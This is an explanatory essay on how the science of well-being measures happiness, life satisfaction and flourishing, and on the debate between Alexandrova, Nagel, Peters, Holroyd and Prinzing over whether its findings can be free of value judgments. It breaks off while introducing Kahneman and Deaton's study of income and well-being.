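# Value judgments in the science of well-being, and what measures of human need can show about what is good for people

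## What does the science of well-being measure?

The science of well-being studies how well people's lives are going and what makes them go better or worse. Psychologists, economists, sociologists, medical researchers and government statisticians all take part, and most of them rely on surveys in which people rate their own feelings and lives. By 2023 close to 90 per cent of the countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, which they also call prudential value. Whether the surveys measure it depends on what one takes it to be, and well-being researchers disagree about that.

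Suppose a painter in her fifties sleeps badly and spends most days anxious about her work. She has twice turned down a salaried teaching post, thinks she is doing the one thing worth doing, and would change almost nothing about her life. She will report misery if asked how she felt yesterday, but a score near the top of the scale if asked how satisfied she is with her life. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Well-being and Philosophy of Science*, calls the miserable but fulfilled artist a favourite example of someone who does well on one account of well-being and badly on another. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) describes the reverse case, an underachieving sitcom enthusiast who feels good nearly all the time but has little friendship or creative work.

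### Three families of questionnaire

Psychologists who study well-being mostly work with one of three conceptions of it. On the oldest, a person does well to the extent that her pleasant feelings outweigh her unpleasant ones. To measure this, the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) has respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm and sad, with five further questions where space allows. Analysts subtract the average rating for bad feelings from the average for good ones, which gives a balance between −10 and +10. If the painter answers 2 for happy, 1 for calm, 8 for worried and 7 for sad, her balance is 1.5 − 7.5 = −6.

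The questions refer to yesterday because people recall feelings most accurately over short spans. Yesterday may have been an unusual day for any one person, so the OECD advises against these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Researchers who want more detail about individuals use experience sampling, in which subjects carry a beeper and rate their emotions whenever it sounds.

Life satisfaction is a judgment about one's life as a whole. The best-known instrument is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which has five statements, each rated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), for a total between 5 and 35. One statement, quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, is "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". The painter might well circle 7. Diener, Emmons and colleagues (1985), in *The Satisfaction With Life Scale*, kept the scale narrow, leaving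 out positive feeling and loneliness, so her bad days would lower her score only if they affected her own judgment of her life. National surveys usually ask a single question, about how satisfied the respondent is with life as a whole these days. The OECD treats this question as the primary measure, to be kept even if a survey has room for no other.

The remaining conception, good functioning, is called "eudaimonic", after the Greek word usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". Researchers ask about several strengths, such as competence, purpose, personal growth and good relations with others. One item in the OECD's list is "Most days I get a sense of accomplishment from what I do". The painter would score high on purpose and growth and probably low on relationships.

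This is a somewhat odd way to measure good functioning. For Aristotle, eudaimonia was more about how a person lived and acted than how she felt. The OECD defines it for survey purposes as a *feeling* that one is living well, which a person can have while functioning poorly. Margolis and colleagues make a related complaint about the Psychological Well-Being Scale, a widely used eudaimonic questionnaire. Some of its items seem to them to measure life satisfaction or low mood, and it has no items on creative achievement.

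The measures diverge in real people less often than the painter's case might suggest, but often enough to matter. In *Optimizing Well-Being*, Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff analysed a national sample of 3,032 Americans aged 25 to 74. They found that subjective well-being (satisfaction plus the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings) and psychological well-being (engagement with life's challenges) were related but distinct. In *SWB as a Measure of Individual Well-Being*, Clark (2015) found that satisfaction, feeling and eudaimonia were quite strongly correlated in three European surveys.

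Margolis and colleagues compared five kinds of measure in three online studies with 504, 303 and 406 participants. After correction for measurement error, the balance of feeling correlated at 0.79 with life satisfaction and at 0.62 with eudaimonia. Even at a correlation of 0.79, nearly two fifths of the variation in one measure is not shared with the other. Some of the agreement may also come from the way people answer questionnaires, since a cheerful respondent tends to choose high numbers throughout.

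The remaining differences change what researchers find. In the same studies, open-mindedness, as personality psychologists measure it, had almost no relation to life satisfaction (0.07) and a substantial one to eudaimonia (0.45). Whether open-minded people appear to have higher well-being therefore depends on the questionnaire. Alexandrova also cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton in which income tracked life satisfaction much better than it tracked happiness. A government that measures well-being by life satisfaction will therefore have a stronger argument for economic growth than one that measures it by happiness.

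### Measures outside psychology

Economists long avoided questionnaires of this sort. Pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare between people, so welfare economists treated well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices and value in money. On this approach, the painter's refusal of the teaching post shows that she preferred painting and so is better off painting. The inference needs strong assumptions, for instance that she knew what the post would be like and chose consistently. Many economists now accept that only some choices reveal what matters to people.

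In medicine, researchers measure quality of life, usually in terms of health, such as symptoms, mood, and whether a patient can look after herself. Respondents to the WHO-5, a five-item index that began in a World Health Organization project in 1998, report how often in the past two weeks they woke up feeling fresh and rested, among other things. Scorers add the answers and multiply the sum by four for a score from 0 to 100. Doctors also use the index to screen for depression, and the painter, who sleeps badly, would probably score low enough to concern a doctor.

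Development economists look at the conditions in which people live. Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum and Partha Dasgupta are most associated with this concern for objective quality of life, and statistical agencies have taken up much of it. According to *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP*, a news report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe now sets out ten dimensions of well-being. They include housing, health, skills and physical safety, and only one is people's own assessment of their lives. A statistician using such a list would need to know the painter's rent and blood pressure as well as her opinion of her life.

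### What the philosophers' theories are about

Older ideas about what makes a life good for the person who lives it lie behind these instruments. A theory of prudential value is an account of which things are good for people in themselves and what makes them good. It doesn't cover things that are useful only because they lead to something else. Sleeping pills, for example, might help the painter, but only by bringing something like rest or relief from worry, which is the kind of good the theory is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, an entry by the philosopher Roger Crisp, follows the usual division of such theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

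Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, and that pleasure is good for us because it is pleasant. In the standard objection, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she lay plugged in and unaware of the deception. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience matters to how their lives go. Hedonists can answer that this reluctance is a useful habit, because people who value novels and friends for their own sake end up with more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly. Crisp thinks it is unsound to dismiss hedonism quickly because of this one thought experiment.

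For desire theorists, a person does well when she gets what she wants. This explains what is missing in the experience machine, since she wanted to write the novel and has not written it. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them. An angry boy, forbidden to go to a nightclub, may want for a moment to shoot himself to spite his mother. Desire theorists therefore tend to give weight to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. But even informed desires can be strange. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass, and philosophers still disagree about whether that would be the best life for her. A deeper objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that we seem to want to write a good novel because we think it worth doing, whereas a desire theorist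 has to say that it is good for us because we want it.

Objective-list theorists say that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some explain this by saying, for instance, that the items perfect human nature or satisfy a basic need; others think that each item simply benefits us in its own way. Critics call such lists elitist. Some reply with a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. Others reply that a theory can be elitist and true. Crisp says we decide what belongs on the list by reflective judgment, and he points out that hedonists and desire theorists have nothing better to go on.

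The questionnaires only partly match these theories. A balance-of-feeling score is reasonably close to what a hedonist wants to know. Life satisfaction is closer to the desire theories because respondents apply their own standards, but being satisfied with one's life differs from having one's desires met. Margolis and colleagues tried to measure desire fulfilment directly by asking people to list the six things they most wanted in life and rate how far they were fulfilling each. A person on Nozick's machine would give herself the highest ratings because she would mistakenly believe she was fulfilling her desires. Eudaimonic questionnaires and the statisticians' lists of living conditions come closest to the objective-list theories, but the questionnaires record people's impressions of themselves, and the lists include items like income that hardly anyone thinks good in itself.

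### Good for her, good, and wanted

"Good for her" is easy to confuse with other kinds of good. If the painter gives her savings to a refugee family, her gift may be morally admirable and good for the family, but it is still an open question whether it is good for her. Aristotle thought that virtue always benefits the virtuous person, but he had to argue for it. The philosopher G. E. Moore doubted that "good for me" meant anything distinct. He thought that either my pleasure is good or my having it is good, and that "for me" adds nothing. Crisp replies that this assumes what Moore had to prove, that plain "good" is the only evaluative notion we need.

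What is good for the painter is also a different idea from what she wants. A young man raised in a monastery may choose to stay because he cannot picture life outside it, and he may be worse off for staying. Desire theorists tie a person's good to her desires, but they defend that view with arguments about cases like his, since it does not follow from the meaning of the words. A judgment about what is good for someone also does not by itself settle how to treat them. Someone can believe that company would be good for the painter and still hold that nobody has the right to push her into it.

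### Thick concepts and two sorts of values

Well-being is what philosophers call a thick concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) explains these as specific evaluative concepts that are also substantially descriptive. Calling an act generous or a murder both describes and judges it. "Red" only describes, while thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" describe very little. Well-being is thick because it is good to have and because having it means something fairly definite, such as having some degree of health and not being depressed or lonely.

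Scientists who study well-being have to consider two kinds of values. Epistemic values, also called cognitive values, are standards for good knowledge, such as accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and coherence. Non-epistemic values are moral, prudential, political or aesthetic. Both influenced the OECD's core survey, which has three questions, on life satisfaction, whether the things one does are worthwhile, and pain over the past week. The OECD chose these questions partly for their statistical quality, which is an epistemic consideration, and partly for their relevance to policy, which involves a view of what governments ought to care about. Statistical tests can show that people answer the pain question consistently, but not that the survey's only question about feelings should be about pain rather than boredom or loneliness.

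Researchers often choose a measure of well-being without noticing that the choice involves a value judgment. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* Alexandrova observes that one researcher may pick a measure because she thinks it captures well-being best, while another uses the one that the founders of her research programme adopted. The second researcher also relies on a judgment about the good life, which she inherits from the founders. Alexandrova calls the resulting findings mixed claims, meaning empirical claims that rest on a value judgment about one of their terms.

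Self-determination theory (SDT), developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is an unusually ambitious attempt to base such judgments on evidence. It holds that all people need autonomy (acting by their own volition), competence and relatedness (close connection with others) in order to grow and be well, whether or not they want these things. SDT researchers consider satisfaction and good feeling too narrow an account of well-being. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Well-being and Eudaimonia* describes wellness as feeling good and functioning well, and includes vitality, the experience of being alive and energetic. It treats the satisfaction of needs both as a cause of well-being and as a component of a well-lived life. An experiment can test whether close relationships make people more energetic, but whether such relationships are themselves part of what is good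 for a person is the kind of question that divides hedonists from their opponents.

The painter, who has plenty of competence but very little company, would interest an SDT researcher. A low relatedness score would be a fact about her, like her satisfaction score and her sleepless nights. What must we add to any of these measurements to conclude what is good for her?

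## Can value judgments be taken out of findings about well-being?

A researcher who adds a definition of well-being as life satisfaction can treat the painter's answers as a measure of how well she is doing, and can study what raises or lowers well-being in thousands of other people. Alexandrova calls the results mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment about what that variable is.

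One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". This is an empirical hypothesis about a statistical relation, so researchers can check it against data. They can define the length of a commute in minutes, but any definition of well-being involves a judgment about what is good for people. In some claims, both variables are value-laden. To find out whether unemployment harms well-being, for instance, researchers also have to judge who is out of work involuntarily.

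The commuting claim is true on some definitions of well-being and false on others. Clark, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), in *How commuting affects subjective wellbeing*, analysed six rounds of yearly interviews with 26,551 workers in England, from 2009/10 to 2014/15. Workers with longer commutes were less satisfied with their jobs and their leisure time, felt more strain, and had poorer mental health on a twelve-question scale for psychological distress. But the same workers were no less satisfied with their lives overall, except for those who had long commutes in all six rounds. Clark and colleagues think that most workers were balancing the journey against better jobs, pay or housing.

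Values do not explain every conflict in this literature. Clark and colleagues also describe two commuting studies that measured life satisfaction with the same German survey. Stutzer and Frey used data for 1985 to 2003 and found that longer commutes went with lower satisfaction. Lorenz used data for 2007 to 2013 and found no link. Lorenz measured distance, while Stutzer and Frey measured time, and commuting itself may have changed between the two periods.

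### Six other roles for values

Values affect science in many ways unrelated to definitions. Alexandrova describes six of them to show that mixed claims are a separate case. A single study of commuting could involve all six.

Researchers would not do a study unless they thought knowledge was worth having. Their values also help decide what they study. The German sociologist Max Weber held that social scientists pick out the small part of reality that has significance for them, and a team might study commuting because it cares about tired parents. Ethical rules then limit how the team may treat the people it studies. For Alexandrova, none of this commits the team to a view of well-being, because it could still define well-being in some technical, value-free way.

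Values can also affect what researchers conclude when the evidence fits two theories equally well. The same evidence might mean that commuting makes people miserable, or that commuters are, in Alexandrova's words, "grim characters to start with". Some philosophers of science, feminists in particular, argue that moral and political values can legitimately settle such a choice. But a definition of well-being does not settle it, since both theories use the same definition.

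Values can also affect how much evidence is enough. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), described an experimenter who tests a batch of medicine for impurities by feeding it to a hundred guinea pigs. Three become seriously ill. The drug may be toxic, or something may have been wrong with those three animals. If the experimenter wrongly passes the drug, people may die, and if he wrongly rejects it, the manufacturer loses money. An experimenter who cares more about lives than money will therefore reject the drug on weaker evidence. Alexandrova argues that even if scientists removed all such considerations from their standards of evidence, a claim about commuting and well-being would still rest on a view of what well-being is.

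Finally, values can corrupt research, as when scientists fudge their data or reject a theory because it is "Jewish". Alexandrova thinks that basing research on a value-laden concept is different, at least on the face of it, though she leaves open that mixed claims might be illegitimate for some other reason. Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that value judgments influence an inquiry illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. A definition of well-being need not do that. Someone might have defined it as life satisfaction in the hope of showing that commuting is harmful, but the English data did not show this.

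In *Values in science*, a reply to Alexandrova, Peters (2020) doubts that the values in mixed claims are separate from those that set research agendas. He thinks a team that chooses to study life satisfaction rather than happiness has chosen which phenomenon to investigate, much like a team that chooses to study commuting rather than diet. Alexandrova separates mixed claims from agenda-setting because people can have moral reasons to study well-being and still define it without values. Peters agrees that they can, but this shows only that some agenda-setting values produce no mixed claims. To make her case, she would have to find a mixed claim whose values set no agenda, and she does not offer one.

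Peters is right as a point of logic, but defining well-being differs from choosing a topic. A team that studies commuting and ignores diet makes no claims about diet, whereas a team that measures well-being purely by feelings claims that the painter is doing badly. Nothing it could learn about how much she values her life would change that finding. Alexandrova gives the reverse case of a constant complainer, who can never count as doing well for researchers who rely on life satisfaction. So the values in a mixed claim may set an agenda, as Peters thinks, but they also determine, given the data, who counts as doing well.

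### Appraising and estimating

The team could avoid this by reporting only that the painter feels bad most of the time. Nagel had already argued that social scientists can always do something like this. He was answering critics who thought facts and values are inseparable in the study of human beings. One of them, the political philosopher Leo Strauss, said that a purely factual description of a concentration camp, with no mention of cruelty, would be a "bitter satire".

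Nagel replied that people use "value judgment" in two senses. He illustrated them with anemia, a condition in which an animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and so is less able to keep its temperature steady. A physiologist who concludes that an animal is anemic has compared it with a standard. Nagel called this a characterizing judgment, and Alexandrova calls it estimating. If the physiologist adds that the anemia is bad, she makes what Nagel called an appraising judgment, one that expresses approval or disapproval. She can estimate without appraising, but she cannot disapprove of the animal's anemia without first judging, independently, that the animal is anemic.

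Nagel admitted that social scientists often describe and evaluate at once. Calling an action cruel, for example, normally condemns it as well as describing it. But physicists do the same when they call a pump inefficient, so he did not think this was special to the study of people. He also admitted that the two judgments are often hard to separate, and that sentences rewritten to separate them may be too clumsy to use. He thought these were practical difficulties that do not show a value-free social science is impossible.

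Noncognitivism, the theory that value judgments express emotions or commands and do not describe the world, may help explain why this view has appealed to people. Franco examines how it relates to arguments for value-neutral science, including Nagel's. If noncognitivism is true, scientists have an obvious reason to avoid value judgments. But the distinction between estimating and appraising does not require noncognitivism. Someone who believes there are facts about what is good for people can still want to know whether a scientist is reporting such a fact or only applying a standard.

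Well-being is a harder case than anemia, though. Nagel described estimating as judging how far something fits a "commonly recognized" and fairly well-defined type. Physiologists broadly agree on what anemia is, so they don't have to state the definition every time. There is no such agreement about well-being, so researchers have to say which standard they are applying.

This is why Alexandrova thinks the natural version of Nagel's proposal is a rule about conditionals. Scientists may investigate claims of the form "If T is operationalized as O, then C", where T is a thick concept such as well-being, O is a way of measuring it, and C is a cause or correlation. They may not investigate the same claims without the "if". With the English data, the commuting claim becomes "If well-being is life satisfaction, then longer commutes are not, for most workers, associated with lower well-being". Another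 conditional is also true: "If well-being is freedom from strain, then longer commutes are associated with lower well-being". The two claims would contradict each other without their conditions, but a hedonist and her opponents can accept both conditionals.

Alexandrova takes her example from the psychologist Jane Gruber, who documented ways that positive emotions can damage problem solving, social bonds and mental health. Gruber concluded that happiness does not always lead to well-being. Rewritten as a conditional, Gruber's claim is that happiness can impede well-being if well-being means functioning well in many areas over a whole life.

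Even people who do not care whether science is value-free have good reasons to write findings this way. Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, an essay in a student philosophy journal, gives the example of an economist who asks people which class they belong to and finds that class is strongly correlated with lifetime savings. If she reports only that class and savings go together, a colleague who thinks of class as occupation may build on her result and go wrong. If she adds the condition that class here means the class people say they belong to, he will see that he needs to check whether the result holds for occupation. If occupation turns out to predict savings better than self-description does, the explanation probably has something to do with people's jobs.

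Holroyd also discusses the philosopher David Ludwig's objection that the list of conditions never ends. A sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends must define "religious" and "friend", and those definitions will contain further disputed terms. Holroyd answers that scientists can state only the conditions that matter for their main conclusion. This seems right as advice to scientists, but it means that some unstated value judgments will remain in the findings.

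### Who chooses the condition?

Alexandrova mainly objects that conditionals move the value judgment elsewhere, since somebody still has to decide what comes after the "if". She considers and rejects three ways a follower of Nagel could make that decision without relying on scientists' own values, all of which Peters defends.

The researcher could take her definition of well-being from the community she studies. Gruber's claim would then be that happiness can impede what that community calls well-being. Alexandrova replies that people disagree about well-being even within one community, and that any way of resolving their disagreement is itself a value judgment. Peters answers that the researcher does not have to resolve it, because she can use the notion most people hold or report how many people hold each one.

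Suppose that 60 per cent of a town's residents think a good life is a satisfied one, and 40 per cent think it is a pleasant one. A researcher who studies satisfaction and labels it "what most residents call well-being" need not share the majority's opinion, so Peters is right that she can keep her own values out. But if the mayor then treats her result as a finding about the town's well-being, he has overruled 40 per cent of the residents, and Alexandrova is right that no survey can justify that. Reporting on both notions avoids the problem, so Peters has the stronger argument as long as the researcher is willing to end up with several findings and no verdict. She must still decide whose opinions to ask for, since the town's children and people who work there but live elsewhere also have a stake in its well-being.

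Alternatively, researchers could study every notion of well-being. They would collect conditional findings about what causes well-being if it is pleasant feeling, what causes it if it is life satisfaction, and so on. Alexandrova objects that psychology's three conceptions are only the beginning, since people have also held that well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state. Nobody can study all of them, and choosing among them means judging which are more plausible. Peters answers that a researcher may pick a notion simply because nobody has examined it yet. The researcher's motive would then be thoroughness, an epistemic value that nobody objects to. Nagel would not object even if she picked a notion because she found it important, since he thought a social scientist's interest in free markets threatened objectivity no more than a physiologist's interest in body temperature.

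Peters is right about Nagel's position, because Nagel never asked scientists to choose their topics without values. But Peters's suggestion about unexamined notions does not remove value judgments from the choice of topics. If no one has studied how commuting affects the number of hats people own, that is not a gap in research on well-being unless owning hats is a serious candidate for what makes life go well. So a field that fills its gaps still depends on judgments about which notions are serious, even if no individual researcher has to decide which one is correct.

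In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post on The Brains Blog, Alexandrova says she sometimes hears the reply that the various measures correlate well enough for the choice between them not to matter much. The commuting study is a counterexample.

The remaining option is a division of labour, in which scientists establish the facts while philosophers, or voters and their representatives, decide what well-being is. Alexandrova thinks a follower of Nagel is most likely to choose this. Her first objection is that some decisions about values come up after a study has begun. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness must decide what makes happiness authentic. Economists who define it as the satisfaction of preferences must separate "clean" preferences from those that should not count. A psychologist who thinks of divorce only as a loss may study the shock and loneliness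 of the first few months, whereas one who sees it as a change in a person's life has reason to follow divorced people for years. Under the division of labour, these researchers would have to keep consulting philosophers throughout their work.

Alexandrova accepts that this could be made to work, perhaps by having an ethicist in the laboratory. Her deeper objection is that it would waste what scientists know about values. Developmental psychologists think that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what happens to orphans in institutions. People who have studied the consequences of divorce came to see it as a possible occasion for growth because of what they found. Alexandrova argues that since learning these facts improved their judgment of what is good for people, they are in a good position to make some of these judgments as scientists.

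Peters replies that the knowledge of developmental psychologists need not be wasted. If the philosophers or voters have the job of making good value judgments, and the psychologists know something relevant, then doing that job well requires listening to them. Holroyd adds that a scientist can explain in her paper why she chose a definition, as long as her conclusion remains conditional.

Peters answers the objection about waste, since a division of labour does not stop people from talking to each other. But he leaves standing the objection about decisions that come up in the middle of research. If the ethicist in the laboratory has to follow the psychologists' advice on dozens of small choices every month, the psychologists are making most of the value judgments and the ethicist is mainly approving them.

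### Does defining terms come before science?

Peters has another way to protect science from values, which does not depend on who chooses the definitions. Even if the choice of definitions is full of value judgments, that makes science value-laden only if defining terms is part of science. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, places the definition of concepts at an "external" stage of science. Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, adds that testing and analysis can then go ahead without moral or political values. Both count the external stage as part of science, but Peters sees no obvious reason not to put it outside. Once a team has defined "well-being" as life satisfaction, anyone can check its results, whether or not they approve of the definition.

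Peters accepts that defining terms can plausibly be counted as part of science, but he argues that facts alone cannot settle whether it is. "Science" is a term of praise, and what people include in it depends partly on their values. So anyone who concludes from mixed claims that science is value-laden has relied on a value judgment.

This argument does show that the conclusion needs an extra premise, but the premise is easy to defend. Holroyd points out that scientists currently choose these definitions, and that it would be odd to say they do so in some other role. Decisions made during research make the boundary between pre-scientific and scientific decisions even harder to draw. A divorce researcher who decides in the third year of a study to keep interviewing people about personal growth is making a value judgment, and even if we call it pre-scientific, it doesn't come before the research.

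Holroyd thinks that scientists should state their findings as conditionals, and that science will remain value-laden even if they do. He thinks Alexandrova treats these two separate questions as one, so that her arguments against the hope of a value-free science look like arguments against writing conditionals. Holroyd's position is the most defensible one, because Alexandrova's best arguments show that the choice of conditions will always involve values somewhere, and scientists can still tell readers what the conditions are. Peters accepts that a conditional finding may still be a mixed claim if the scientist who wrote it also believes that well-being consists in life satisfaction. But he thinks such a claim is harmless and guards against both inattention (overlooking one's own value judgments) and imposition (forcing them on the people studied).

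### Can positive psychology do without values?

Alexandrova and Peters mostly discuss what scientists could write, while Prinzing, in *Positive psychology is value-laden*, looks at what positive psychologists have written. Positive psychology is the study of the psychological side of living well. Its founder, Martin Seligman, says that it "describes rather than prescribes", and he and Diener wrote that they believe social science should do the same. Yet Seligman also described its subject as "what makes life most worth living", and he opens a popular book by telling readers that the book will help them flourish. He and Diener urged governments to rely on measures of well-being more than on economic ones, which makes sense only if governments ought to promote well-being. Some SDT researchers are more open about prescribing and call their theory "unabashedly prescriptive and proscriptive".

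Prinzing considers several ways of removing value judgments from the field. One is to report only what people themselves think. Diener and his colleagues defended their measure this way, arguing that ordinary people, not "kings and mandarins", should decide whether their lives are desirable. But they measured the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feeling as well as satisfaction, and so assumed that pleasant feelings are good for people. Not everyone agrees. A workaholic may gladly give up pleasure for a promotion. Millions of people visit Auschwitz every year, expecting to find it painful, because they think such experiences belong in a meaningful life.

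Researchers would still be making a value judgment if they dropped the questions about feeling and asked people only how well their lives are going by their own standards. The principle that each person should decide for herself is a value judgment too, though a popular one in liberal democracies. Prinzing argues that this approach also misjudges some people's lives by their own standards. People remember past feelings badly and give too much weight to the most intense and most recent moments, so a hedonist may report after a dull month that her life is going poorly when, on her own view, it has been going very well. Respondents also complete the Satisfaction With Life Scale in seconds, and people's opinions about what matters can change a great deal after a little careful thought.

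Researchers could also study happiness as a mere state of mind and let others say whether it is good. Prinzing cites research by Phillips and colleagues on how people use the word. Participants rated a person with a morally good or meaningful life as happier than a person in the same psychological state whose life was less good or meaningful. People who call someone happy therefore seem to be partly evaluating that person's life. Phillips and colleagues suggest that psychologists could adopt a technical definition, as physicists have done for light. Prinzing thinks social scientists have less freedom to do this, because newspaper readers will take a finding about "happiness" to be about what they call happiness. And the more the technical definition departs from the ordinary one, the less we learn about the thing we wanted to understand.

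These arguments are strong against a neutral measure of well-being, but weaker against the claim that psychologists can avoid value judgments at all. A psychologist who counts how many cheerful hours people had yesterday, and calls them cheerful hours, makes no claim about anyone's well-being and misleads nobody. Prinzing would answer that such a study is of no use to someone who wants to know how to live unless we add that cheerfulness is good. He shows, then, that a field cannot both avoid value judgments and do what positive psychology set out to do. He thinks giving up that aim would be a very bad idea.

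He would like researchers to state their value judgments as plainly as their statistical methods. They might write that they chose a construct because they believe it is an important part of human well-being, and then give their reasons. Some researchers already include "value disclosures" in their talks, but he finds this too cagey, since nobody "discloses" a statistical method. As a warning, he notes that psychiatrists once listed homosexuality as a disorder. He thinks the mistake was that for a long time nobody seriously questioned this judgment about what is bad for people. He doesn't fault psychiatrists for making such a judgment, since a concept like disorder requires one.

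A follower of Nagel could agree with nearly all of this and still prefer to state findings conditionally. Prinzing would have researchers say which view of well-being they accept, whereas Nagel would have them say only which one they used.

### Choosing which condition to act on

Suppose a transport minister wants to know whether shorter commutes would improve well-being. The English study has one finding for well-being as life satisfaction and another for well-being as freedom from strain. Interviewing more commuters might make either finding more precise, but it would not show which one she should use.

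The people in this debate agree that evidence alone cannot settle questions of value. Nagel's example was that economists can agree that pure competition will not give everyone economic security, but may never agree on whether a society should guarantee it. Prinzing says that empirical methods can help people reach their goals but cannot show which goals are worth pursuing. Peters would have philosophers or elected politicians make the value judgments, with advice from scientists. Alexandrova would let scientists make some of them, partly because the facts they learn can improve their views about what is good for people. Whoever makes these judgments will have to decide how well a person is doing if she is strained and short of free time but satisfied with her life.

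## What would make value-laden findings trustworthy?

Whatever standard the transport minister chooses, the commuters have reason to ask who chose it and whether they could have objected. Alexandrova names two ways in which scientists lose people's trust. One is imposition, which means building into research a view of well-being that the people studied have good reason to reject. Her example is a proposal by Kahneman and other researchers to measure national well-being only by the average balance of good feelings over bad. Citizens who think that a nation's well-being also includes kindness, mutual trust or a sustainable way of life can fairly object.

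Inattention is making a value judgment without noticing it. Some economists define how much something adds to people's well-being as what they are willing to pay for it, so they see no value judgment to justify. Alexandrova reports that a Treasury economist told a British civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply "what evaluation means". If willingness to pay defines the benefit, a poor woman who can spare two pounds a month for cleaner air gains less from it than a rich neighbour who would pay fifty. Whether she actually does can't be settled by definition.

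A researcher can notice her own value judgment and still impose it on the people she studies. For example, she may be doing this if she openly announces that she will measure the well-being of nuns by how cheerful they feel.

### Criticism and impartiality

Philosophers who accept that values have a place in science have mostly relied on criticism to keep those values in check. Helen Longino argues that a scientific community needs places for criticism, a habit of responding to it, public standards and equality of intellectual authority. Hugh Lacey wants research programmes that start from different outlooks. Alexandrova replies that the science of well-being already has plenty of variety, but this has not solved the problem. Researchers still pick measures because they are easy to use, have good statistical properties or are customary in their discipline. They could criticise one another's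 samples for years without asking whether their questionnaires capture what is good for people.

Longino and Alexandrova disagree less than they seem to. Longino wants scientists to subject their background assumptions to criticism, and a definition of well-being is a background assumption. Alexandrova argues that a general demand for criticism doesn't specifically require criticising that assumption on moral grounds.

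Impartiality requires that only epistemic values, such as accuracy, decide whether scientists accept a hypothesis. An Aristotelian who believes that only virtuous people flourish might include virtue in her measure of well-being. If she then studied a community of sociopaths, she would find that they were doing badly, and her values would have largely guaranteed that result. Strict impartiality forbids her finding, but it also forbids every other mixed claim, since any definition of well-being rules out some findings in advance.

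Alexandrova therefore considers a weaker version. Scientists may use values to choose their measures, methods and standards of evidence, but values must play no further part in whether they accept the hypothesis. The Aristotelian can meet this requirement by honestly reporting whatever her virtue-laden questionnaire shows. The requirement would stop her from fudging the data, but it would not answer sociopaths who might reasonably object that she had decided the matter before studying them.

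### Trust in the procedure

Alexandrova wants procedural objectivity, which depends on how people conduct an inquiry rather than what they conclude. The process has to be transparent and legitimate, and no person or group should be able to hijack it. She argues that there can be good procedures for handling values, although people have often thought that procedural objectivity required impersonal procedures, free of anyone's values. If a community has had a chance to examine and control the values in a piece of research, its members have a reason to trust those values, even if they still doubt the statistics.

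Part of the reason is responsibility. In her post on The Brains Blog, Alexandrova imagines a scientist who announces that happy workers are more productive, and an employer who then uses the finding to identify miserable workers and fire them. She says that the legitimacy of the science doesn't depend on getting well-being right. Her standard is therefore easier to meet than truth, but it also provides less assurance. A community could follow a fair procedure and agree on a mistaken view of the good life. Its members could then trust that nobody had smuggled the view in, without knowing whether it was correct.

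She proposes that scientists state the value judgments in their measures, check whether a finding holds under rival conceptions of well-being, and, if it doesn't, choose a conception through deliberation that includes the people affected.

Researchers can follow the rule about stating values with a single sentence in the methods section, saying that the study assumes well-being to be a favourable balance of feelings. Those who put their findings in conditional form have already done this. But sometimes researchers have not decided what they are assuming. For example, some have measured child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. None of them thinks these things *are* child well-being, and they usually leave open what it is. Alexandrova counts this as a failure of objectivity, because people cannot examine a judgment that nobody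 has formulated. She also wants scientists to acknowledge that there are alternatives, and that the disagreement is partly about values, not only convenience.

Some findings hold despite such disagreement. Good measures of child well-being are meant to capture the conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people. If a vaccination programme improves these conditions, it benefits children whether well-being is pleasure, satisfaction or a list of objective goods. Alexandrova calls this objectivity "on the cheap", because nobody has to settle what well-being is.

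Alexandrova tests the child measures against the major theories that people in Western societies now hold. Choosing those theories is itself a value judgment, so her objection to Nagel's followers also applies to her own rule. The rule reduces the number of value judgments that matter, but a community that understands well-being as knowledge of God could still object that nobody tested the measures against its conception.

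### Does more money mean more well-being?

Alexandrova's main example of a finding that fails this check is about income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked people to imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them at 0 and the best possible at 10, and to say where they stood. They also asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt enjoyment, sadness or worry for much of it.

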